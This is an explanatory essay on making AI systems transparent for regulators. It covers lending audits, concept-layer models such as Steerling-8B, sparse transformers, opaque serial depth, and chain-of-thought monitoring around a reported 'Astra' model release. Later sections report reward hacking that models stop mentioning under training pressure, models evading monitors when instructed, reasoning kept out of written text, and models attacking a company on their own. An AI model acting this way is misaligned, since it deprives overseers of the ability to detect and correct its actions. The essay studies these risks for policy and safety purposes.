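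Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that an accurate model often needs some leakage because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. Leakage is benign if correcting a mistaken concept still improves the prediction. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that a correction can make the prediction worse even when a model meets the conditions proposed for benign leakage. Training a model to do well when someone corrects every concept doesn't reliably prevent this harm when a busy doctor corrects only a few. Adding a training penalty substantially reduced the problem.

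Benign leakage might be acceptable in a hospital that mainly wants accurate readings, but it would defeat the purpose of a lending law, because the concepts in Ana's letter wouldn't be the full reasons she was refused. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that a model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions even if it doesn't leak. But without leakage, the prediction follows from the concepts shown, even when the prediction is wrong.

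### A readable scorecard with an opaque input

A lender could get a similar result with an ordinary scorecard. Suppose it replaces the age of Ana's oldest account with "spending stability", a score from 1 to 10 that a language model gives her after reading her bank statements. Each step is worth 4 points. Ana has 45 points from her other two inputs and needs 80 to get the loan, so her spending stability must be at least 9. The language model gives her a 5, which brings her back to 65 points.

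The card still has three lines that anyone can add up. But the language model has decided her application, and she can't find out which purchases counted against her.

To cover this case, the law would have to apply to the whole path from Ana's documents to the decision. It could let an opaque model supply an input only if a person can check that input against the source. "One card payment was 12 days late" would qualify because Ana can look at the statement, but "Spending stability: 5" wouldn't. The lender would show her each extracted fact and its source, and the examiner would check a random sample against the documents.

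The rules for slot machines are already this broad. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* defines a "control program" as any software that affects the result of a wager by determining win or loss, including the software that generates the random numbers. American bank supervisors' 2026 guidance, by contrast, leaves out generative AI, so it would cover Ana's scorecard but not the language model that feeds it.

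### An official who always agrees

The lender could also keep its boosted trees and have a loan officer approve each recommendation. It could then say that a person decides every loan, even if the officer handles 400 files in an eight-hour day and has 72 seconds for each.

A careful officer would agree with a good model most of the time, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the officer is approving its recommendations without review. To check, the examiner could have the lender hide the recommendation on a random sample of files. If the officer agrees with the trees on 98% of files when the recommendation is visible and 75% when it's hidden, the recommendation is changing the outcome for about 23 in every 100 applicants.

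The law could treat a model as deciding loans if its influence exceeds a set level. That would be a clearer rule for lenders than the EU's test of whether they "draw strongly" on a score. Alternatively, the law could require the loan officer to record a decision and reasons before seeing any opaque recommendation, and require the lender to justify any later change to that decision.

### Confirming which model is in use

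The examiner now has to make sure that the lender uses the model it showed her. Nevada does this for slot machines with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Hash Verifier* calculates a program's hash and looks up whether the state has approved the program. A casino that runs an unapproved or significantly modified machine faces discipline under *Nevada Revised Statutes 463.305* (2020). The board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* typically treat a revision to approved software as a modification too.

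Unlike a slot machine, which an inspector can examine on the casino floor, a lender's model runs on a server, and the lender could show the examiner an approved file while scoring applicants with another. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) proposes a public registry of audited models, with cryptographic evidence that a prediction came from the registered version. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists such checks as an unsolved problem, partly because the secure hardware they rely on adds a lot of computation.

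An examiner can check past scorecard decisions by getting the applicants' inputs from the credit bureau and adding up the points herself. If a hidden model had changed 2% of decisions, a random sample of 200 decisions would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them. Repeating the check each quarter would also reveal later changes.

Complex models are harder to audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that switches models after an audit but keeps the same answers for the cases the auditor tried. If the company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, the auditor can't guard against this better than by choosing cases at random. With Ana's original scorecard, an examiner could try all 27 combinations, so no answer could change later without contradicting the audit.

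### What access does an auditor need?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also see and work with everything inside the model. Outside-the-box access covers the code, training data, documents and details of how the company uses the system.

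Black-box access isn't enough to enforce the lending law, because an auditor can't use it to study a system's components separately. She might never learn that a language model had supplied one of the scorecard's inputs. She needs the model itself, the code that prepares its inputs and, for a concept bottleneck, the means to retrain it. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to limit the risk of leaks, such as letting auditors run any test on a model without being able to copy it. If a lender claims a trade secret, a court could review the material, as in the EU.

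A regulator with full access to a neural network still might not be able to establish what it does. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that an audit is useful only if a second auditor would reach the same conclusion. Two examiners who add up Ana's points will get the same total, but current methods of tracing a behaviour to particular parts of a network don't meet that standard. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) likewise describes verifying such claims as a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public.

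### Will audits make lenders understand their models?

Audits can also give a company a reason to keep its model opaque. In *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, Lambin and Raizonville (2022) describe a company whose expected fine is

(1 − p) × m × η × F,

where 1 − p is the chance that its algorithm does something illegal, m is the chance of an audit, η is the chance that the audit detects the problem, and F is the fine.

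Suppose a lender has a 20% chance of unknowingly breaking the law and a 50% chance of being audited, and would be fined $10 million if an audit found a violation. If its model is so opaque that an audit would find a violation only 30% of the time, its expected fine is $300,000. A readable model might raise the detection rate to 90% and the expected fine to $900,000. The lender would be better off with the readable model only if it used the model to find and fix problems before an audit. If that reduced the chance of a violation to 5%, the expected fine would fall to $225,000.

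Lambin and Raizonville find that audits always encourage companies to understand their algorithms if that understanding doesn't make the auditor's job easier. If it makes the job much easier, companies may deliberately make their algorithms harder to understand. Requiring companies to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can worsen this problem, because the regulator may then audit the more explainable ones more often. In such cases, they suggest considering either no audits or a minimum standard of explainability. An architecture mandate is such a standard, and it prevents companies from using complexity to avoid scrutiny if the fine for using an opaque model is large enough.

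### Would an outcome standard be easier to enforce?

An outcome standard avoids having to define transparency, but a lender can cheat on the test. Suppose the law limits the gap in approval rates between two groups, and an auditor sends the lender 400 test applications, half from each group. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lender whose gap is one percentage point over the limit can pass by changing two answers. If the auditor secretly knows the right answers for 20 of the applications, she has only about a 10% chance of catching the cheating.

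Companies do watch what regulators test. Godinot and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads that came up. For model audits, they propose making the company answer a much larger set of questions and using cryptography to hide which answers the auditor reads. The company would then have to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. The auditor also needs data that the company doesn't know about, because *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that a company can always manipulate an audit based only on public information.

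Testing can also miss rare harms. If a model wrongly refuses one applicant in 10,000 because of an unusual combination of facts, a random test of 5,000 applicants has a 61% chance of including no such case. If the model is a short list of rules, someone reading it might spot the one responsible.

Some data may not exist. A lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused, and it may not know which applicants belong to a protected group, whereas the 2024 study of switched models assumes that the auditor knows this about everyone. Without this information, the examiner can check that a scorecard is readable, but she can't tell whether its points are fair or accurate. A lender could comply fully with the transparency law and still refuse far too many people, so the regulator would also need to test outcomes.

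## Can large language models be built to be transparent?

Ana's scorecard is readable because it has three inputs and answers one question. A large language model has no such limits. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the tokens that come next. The scorecard allows 27 combinations of inputs, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different inputs of just ten tokens.

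An additive model can't handle text by giving each word a fixed number of points, because a word's effect depends on its neighbours. "Late" should count against a borrower in "her payment was late" but not in "her late husband". A language model may also be used to translate a contract or correct a computer program, so nobody can list in advance all the factors that ought to matter. Developers have therefore kept the large network and tried to make parts of it readable.

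### A text model limited to approved concepts

A language model is easier to make transparent if it has only one job. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, built a model that reads a description of a car accident and decides whether the insured driver was fully, partly or not at all liable. An insurer can base this decision on a driver running a red light, but not on the driver's nationality. Kenny and Shah took BERT, a small language model from 2018, and made its decision pass through eight approved concepts. An expert decided whether each concept should count for or against liability, and training could change only how much it counted.

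Accuracy fell from 68.7% to 60.8% on the accident descriptions and from 84.2% to 77.4% on a second data set of beer reviews. But a version that chose its own concepts got 69.0% on the accidents, so using only a few concepts didn't cause the drop. Another version kept the approved concepts but let the model interpret each sentence in light of the whole description. It recovered much of the lost accuracy, reaching 66.3%, but the concept it matched most strongly to a sentence was correct only 20% of the time, down from 46%.

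Four of the eight concepts are statements that one of the drivers is or isn't liable, so an explanation based on them can nearly repeat the decision. More specific concepts would give a claimant more information, but people would have to label examples of each one. The two firms that labelled this data agreed only about 61% of the time, even by a lenient measure.

### The concept layer in Steerling-8B

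The company Guide Labs has tried to do something similar for a general-purpose model. It released Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), in February 2026. Its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), explains how the model adds a concept layer just before the output:

1. An ordinary network of 32 layers turns the text into 4,096 numbers for each position, called the hidden state.
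2. The concept layer gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of 33,732 named concepts, such as "Risk and Danger", and 101,196 unnamed ones that the model found for itself.
3. Each concept has its own list of 4,096 numbers. The layer multiplies each list by the concept's score and adds up the results.
4. The layer adds back whatever part of the hidden state the concepts didn't reproduce.
5. The output stage turns the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score makes a token more likely.

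The last step uses only multiplication and addition, so the score of a token y splits exactly into

Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W) + ε · W,

where kᵢ is the score of named concept i and Kᵢ is its list of numbers, uⱼ and Uⱼ are the same for unnamed concept j, ε is the leftover, and W is the output stage's list of numbers for token y. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

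Suppose someone asks the model whether to put all her savings into one stock, and it is considering the token "diversify". With invented numbers, the sum might look like this:

| Component | Concept score | Effect on "diversify" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing and Capital Markets | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Risk and Danger | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| All unnamed concepts | | | 2.1 |
| Leftover | | | 0.4 |
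| **Total** | | | **5.0** |

In the finished model, at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones contribute to each token.

Software produced the concept names. One language model tagged 44 million passages, a program grouped the tags into concepts, and a trained labeller applied the concepts to the training text. To check the names, Guide Labs showed people the words most strongly associated with 34 of the concepts. Participants rated the software's names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. In an earlier round with 100 concepts, though, participants judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in only 55% of responses.

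### How much do the named concepts explain?

According to the company, the concept layer contributes 87.6% of the model's output, and the leftover contributes the rest. But this counts named and unnamed concepts together. In the invented example, concepts supply 4.6 of the 5.0 points, or 92%, but the named ones supply only half. A reader who wanted to know why the model chose "diversify" would need the share for named concepts.

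The leftover also means that the concept layer doesn't restrict what passes through it. The layer adds back everything the concepts missed, so it sends the output stage the same numbers it received. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version that had no leftover and so forced every prediction through concepts. When Guide Labs compared the two designs in a smaller model, the one without a leftover did clearly worse, scoring about 31% on a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 36% for the one with it. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the leftover from the finished model has only a small effect on several tasks. The leftover may therefore matter more during training than afterwards.

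An exact sum doesn't guarantee that the names are right, either, because the contributions would still add up if someone shuffled all 33,732 names. Even with the right names, a reader learns that "Risk and Danger" raised a token's score but not how the 32 layers before it determined that the concept applied. The technical report acknowledges this limit and does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

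The announcement also promises to trace each output to the training data that "drove" it, but the technical report describes a search for training passages that resemble the output and doesn't claim that those passages caused it.

### Do the concepts drive the output?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Steerling-8B*, objects that Guide Labs trained the model's concepts to match labels, which could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The general worry is that a developer who trains a model to score well on a measure of transparency can no longer trust that measure.

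The arithmetic resolves part of this objection. Each concept's contribution is part of the token's score, so removing it changes the score by exactly that amount, as long as the leftover stays fixed. If the model recalculated the leftover, the new leftover would cancel the change. But information that a concept's name doesn't suggest could still leak into its score, as happened in the X-ray models.

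To prevent this, Guide Labs sometimes replaced the model's concept scores with the correct labels for much of the training, so that the output stage learned to work with the labels' intended meaning. It also penalised overlap between the named concepts and the rest of the hidden state. But Guide Labs phased out the label replacement during the final stage of training, because a model in use has no correct labels to rely on.

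The company also tested whether adding a concept's list of numbers to the hidden state made the model write about that concept. This worked badly at first, and about a third of the less common concepts never became active. After extra training, the text scored 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 1.06 out of 2 for quality. An earlier version had scored 0.03 for expressing the concept without any intervention, and 0.91 when the prompt named the concept, with a quality score of 1.59. So the lists of numbers do affect what the model writes about, but this doesn't show that the named concepts explain its ordinary answers.

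An outside test, reported in *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. The researchers gave the model 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction, and it caught 51 of the hazards. They then tested, on the 132 hazard cases written by a doctor, whether changing the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard corrected the model's mistakes.

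| Change | Missed hazards it fixed (of 85) | Correct answers it spoiled (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the hazard concepts | 17 | 25 |
| Turn off random concepts | 26 | 29 |

The difference between the two was no bigger than chance would produce. Turning off hazard concepts should also have made the model miss more hazards, but that setting performed best among the hazard-concept settings in the main comparison.

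This test has weaknesses as evidence about the concept layer. Steerling-8B flagged 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the harmless cases, so it had little skill for any concept to explain. Basu and colleagues also found that 99.92% of concept scores were close to zero, and took this as a sign that concepts contribute very little. But 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is 27, about what we should expect from a design that uses no more than 32 at a time. The test does suggest that a hospital couldn't rely on editing concepts to correct this model's mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the concepts have no effect.

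### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, as reported in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The paper's figures for the other models come from their developers' reports.

| Model | Knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
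| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The other six models average about 58%, so Steerling-8B's average is roughly a tenth lower. According to Guide Labs, they used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, which makes Steerling-8B's result respectable. But it beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of its school maths score, which improved after a final stage of training with extra maths. On the other six tests, it averages about 53%, slightly behind both.

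These comparisons can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in their training data and in other ways. Guide Labs ran a better test by training pairs of models, at several sizes, that differed only in whether they had the layer. It found that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that didn't grow with scale, which Ismail and colleagues call a "fixed tax". But the largest models in the technical report's comparison used about 3 × 10^20 arithmetic operations, roughly 1/250 as many as Steerling-8B, so we don't know whether the reduction would stay small in a frontier model.

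### Removing most of the connections

Steerling-8B leaves most of its network unreadable and adds names near the end. OpenAI researchers tried to make the network itself readable by training small models in which most weights were zero (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In an ordinary, or dense, network, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron draws on many others and may take part in many unrelated tasks. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

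They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task when they froze every other part at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones in dense models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one. A later component finds the detected mark and copies its type to the output. The circuit did the task almost perfectly on its own.

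A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model use too few brackets, and when they tested this, the model did so. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a failure they hadn't yet seen is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible description of it would be.

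The disadvantage is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied by hand. They conclude that training an interpretable frontier model this way is infeasible. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and using them to learn what to look for in larger models.

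Software might take over some of the work of interpreting a model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether individual weights could be explained one at a time. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be, far more than in dense ones. But with an explanation of each weight, a reader still wouldn't know how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

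### Other designs

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, groups existing designs under five principles. One is to align a model's internal parts with human concepts, as in Steerling-8B, and another is sparsity, as in OpenAI's models. The other three are to use functions that people can follow, to divide the model into separate modules, and to represent information in a form that splits into parts. Backpack language models, for instance, which are much smaller than Steerling-8B, give each word several "sense" vectors, lists of numbers that can stand for its different meanings.

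These principles make different things readable. If a model had separate modules for law and medicine, a regulator could see which one handled a question but not how it reached the answer. A model built on any of these principles could satisfy a rule that required only that a language model be "interpretable".

### The distance to a frontier model

As of August 2026, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available interpretable-by-design language model. Most frontier developers keep their models' sizes secret, but Meta released one in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Steerling-8B.

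Steerling-8B's training took about 7.6 × 10^22 operations, about 1/130 of the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. A weight-sparse model would need 10^27 to 10^28 operations to match a dense model trained with 10^25. Steerling-8B solves fewer than half of the problems on a school maths test and 8.5% of the tasks on a basic programming test, while frontier models solve nearly all of both.

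Suppose the language model Steerling-8B read Ana's bank statements and gave her a 5 for "spending stability". She could see which named concepts had raised the score of the token "5", along with a larger number of unnamed ones. The model could also highlight the words in her statements that seemed to matter most, but the highlights could be wrong because they would be estimates based on how sensitive the output was to each word. She couldn't follow how the model's 32 layers had turned her purchases into those concepts. If the law required a readable path all the way from her statements to the decision, the lender couldn't use this model for the rating.

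## How much of a frontier model's reasoning can people read?

Steerling-8B attaches names to numbers inside its network. Frontier models are readable in a different way, because they write out their working, usually in ordinary language, before they answer a hard question. Researchers call this text the chain of thought.

If a frontier model rated Ana's spending stability, it might first write that her salary arrives on the same day each month, that she was overdrawn twice in the spring, and that a 5 seems fair. Unlike a LIME explanation, this text is part of how the model reaches its answer, because the model rereads it as it writes. But the computation behind each word is as hard to follow as it is in any other large network.

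### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Almost all frontier models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. To choose each token, the model runs through the stack once, from bottom to top. Each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but no layer can pass results back down. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and starts again at the bottom. The text is therefore the only way for results from higher layers to reach lower ones.

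This limits how much step-by-step reasoning the model can do without writing anything down. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. The model can't solve a problem with 500 steps, each depending on the one before, in a single pass unless it finds a shortcut. A wider network could do more steps at once, but these steps have to be done in order. The model can still solve the problem by writing down intermediate results and continuing from them, as people do in long division.

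Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step, counted in simple operations with at most two inputs each. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the totals.

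Strictly, a model's depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same outputs. Finding that circuit is probably impractical, so they calculate an upper limit from the model's design. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, the limit is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations, so the depth comes almost entirely from the layers.

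Counting whole layers is cruder but makes designs easier to compare. An ordinary model with 100 layers has a depth of 100. If its developer makes 40 of those layers run three times before each token, the depth becomes 60 + 3 × 40 = 180, although the model has no additional weights. Engineers call this technique recurrent depth and call a model that uses it a looped transformer.

A more radical design, called latent reasoning or neuralese, skips the token and feeds the numbers from the top layer straight back to the bottom layer. The table shows what each design could do in 1,000 steps.

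| Design | Layers passed through | Longest stretch without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, writes a token at each step | 100,000 | 100 |
| 40 of the 100 layers run three times, writes a token at each step | 180,000 | 180 |
| 100 layers, passes on its internal numbers instead of a token | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The first and third models can reason for equally long, but people can check the first one's reasoning every 100 layers. If a model stored its internal numbers in a permanent memory and reused them in later conversations, there would be no upper limit on how long it could reason without people being able to check.

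### Which steps count as readable?

The depth of a model depends on what counts as a readable step, which can be a matter of judgement. Google's DiffusionGemma produces many tokens in parallel and revises them over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives it a depth of 23,571 if the intermediate results count as readable, which is 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model. If they don't count, the depth is roughly 48 times as large in the worst case, though the model normally stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

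*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition. A step counts as readable if the model first learned to produce material people can understand at that step, such as text or code, and if the developer hasn't since added new kinds of output or made the model use its tokens to encode something else. An examiner could apply this test before training begins, using only the design, the training plan and the intended use.

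The definition is designed to exclude the effects of ordinary later training, so a model's depth would stay the same even if that training turned its reasoning into gibberish. The measure limits how much a model can do between pieces of text, but it doesn't establish that anyone can understand the text or that the text is true.

### The 2025 position paper

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues for reading a model's chain of thought. Models planning to misbehave often write down their intentions, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and a monitor, usually another AI model, can read the reasoning and flag it. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, in this case mainly from its chain of thought.

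They gave two reasons why this works. On hard tasks, a transformer has to write out some of its reasoning. On easier ones, it may do so without needing to, which is less dependable. They thought the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, would probably require planning that the model has to write out.

They also called this opportunity fragile, and listed ways to lose it:

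- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, may let the text drift away from normal language.
- Developers may train the text itself to look good, so that it no longer reflects how the model reaches its answers.
- Training the final answers may change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both.
- New architectures may let models reason without text.

The paper asked developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) and consider them when deciding what to train and release. A developer considering an architecture with unreadable reasoning might weigh whether to use it and, if it released the model, explain the decision in the system card. The paper didn't call for a ban, and it allowed that a small loss of monitorability could be worthwhile if it came with much better behaviour.

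### What the written reasoning can leave out

Ana can't rely on the argument from necessity. Rating a bank statement from 1 to 10 probably takes little step-by-step reasoning, so a model might give her a 5 in one pass because of where she shops, then write that the rating was based on her salary. Nothing in a transformer's design prevents this. Even on a hard task, the model might write down only the harmless parts of its reasoning.

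Researchers test how often the reasoning text is revealing by setting up cases where they already know the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used three kinds of test. In the first, the researchers changed the model's instructions in some cases, and a monitor had to identify those cases from the reasoning. In the second, the monitor had to identify which steps led to a correct answer. In the third, it had to predict some property of the response. The paper found most frontier models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", and monitors caught more by reading the reasoning than by watching actions alone.

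Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an experiment from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google analysed a small training run that had put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. At the start, the model didn't mention 11.2% of its reward hacks, in which it exploited flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. By the end, it didn't mention 36.4% of them. Signs of hacking in its solutions rose by about a quarter, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

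Ana's lender might not see the full text anyway, since companies that sell access to a frontier model may provide only a summary of its reasoning. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on some long tasks.

### The Astra episode

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, the news site The Information reported that the company had built it with recurrent depth. The technique lets a smaller, cheaper model do more, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

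*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) collected other reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models, acting on their own, attacked the company Hugging Face. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

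OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its model from 2023. He didn't deny using recurrence but said OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had also signed the 2025 paper, so people on both sides of the dispute had helped write the original warning.

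If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from the third row of the table. But the figure compares Astra with GPT-4, not with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100, Sol 50 and Astra 200, both newer models would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

### How much harder is Astra to monitor?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and reported that it was harder to monitor than Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what it writes. The Stack reported in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* that monitors with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning also did worse with Astra than with Sol at most output lengths.

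Two of the measures in the table below come from AISI. The first is the time people need to solve competition maths problems that the model gets right half the time without written reasoning. The second, controllability, is how often the model follows an instruction about its written reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. A model that can do this might also be able to keep a plan out of its written reasoning. OpenAI ran its own test of controllability, and the table gives its result for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

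| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Maths without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Controllability (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Controllability, medium-length reasoning (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The maths result may be too high, because AISI couldn't rule out that Astra had seen some of the problems during training. AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. AISI had little time for testing and didn't check whether Astra could evade a monitor.

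When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, mainly on tasks that needed little reasoning. In one test, learning about a monitor was enough to make it write less. But when researchers gave it a secret maths task that needed long reasoning, a monitor with access to both its text and its actions always detected the task. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

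Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, thinks this is too reassuring. Even if people monitor its written reasoning, a model could use that reasoning to work through the harmless steps of a harmful plan and leave out the purpose.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is encouraging, but Mowshowitz objects that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour depends on reading its reasoning, which is now less informative.

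### What makes models harder to monitor?

OpenAI staff blamed the decline on Astra's greater intelligence, not on its architecture or on training that targeted the text. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder whatever the architecture. Three days after the release, he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

Mowshowitz agrees that capability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. Based on earlier models, Mowshowitz would have expected Astra to manage maths problems of five to nine minutes without written reasoning, not 30.9 minutes. Recurrent depth could account for some of the difference, as could training data that now contains many discussions of how laboratories monitor their models.

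In November, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Its researchers looked at four parts of model development: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text; architecture; reinforcement learning; and training data written by other models. They used the same two kinds of measure as AISI, the ability to reason without written text and controllability, rather than measuring monitorability itself.

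| What changes | Effect |
|---|---|
| Better text prediction after pretraining | More reasoning without written text |
| Some architectural changes | More reasoning without written text |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Data written by other models | Can increase controllability |

The measure of text prediction was perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The finding is awkward because lowering perplexity, a basic goal of pretraining, also lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post that collects further evidence, also reports a strong correlation and notes that architectural changes can add to the effect.

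Both measures concern what a model *can* do. A model may still write out its working when it could solve a problem without doing so, and may never try to censor its reasoning even if it could. OpenAI accepts that the measures are imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

The effect of reinforcement learning is less settled. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that controllability fell quickly with more training after pretraining, and took this as good news. By November it had found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. The effect presumably depends on what the training rewards, so a regulator couldn't treat the amount of reinforcement learning as a sign of safety or danger.

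### Would a limit on depth keep reasoning readable?

By Pachocki's account, Astra would have complied with a law capping the depth of frontier models at twice that of GPT-4, but it would still have been much harder to monitor than Sol. Such a cap doesn't stop developers from improving pretraining, which lets a model do more with the same number of layers. It also doesn't affect how later training changes the text a model writes.

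A stricter cap might have helped if recurrent depth caused part of the decline. The best test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they have the recurrent loop and compare how well monitors do on each. Without that comparison, OpenAI's explanation and Mowshowitz's doubts are both plausible.

The cap would still rule out the designs that worry researchers most. An increase from 100 layers to 180 is small compared with one from 100 to 100,000. If a model could reason through that many layers without writing text, the argument that hard tasks force it to write down its reasoning would no longer apply. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in open models and would probably keep growing slowly if developers continued to scale up ordinary transformers. A cap could therefore leave developers room to build larger models.

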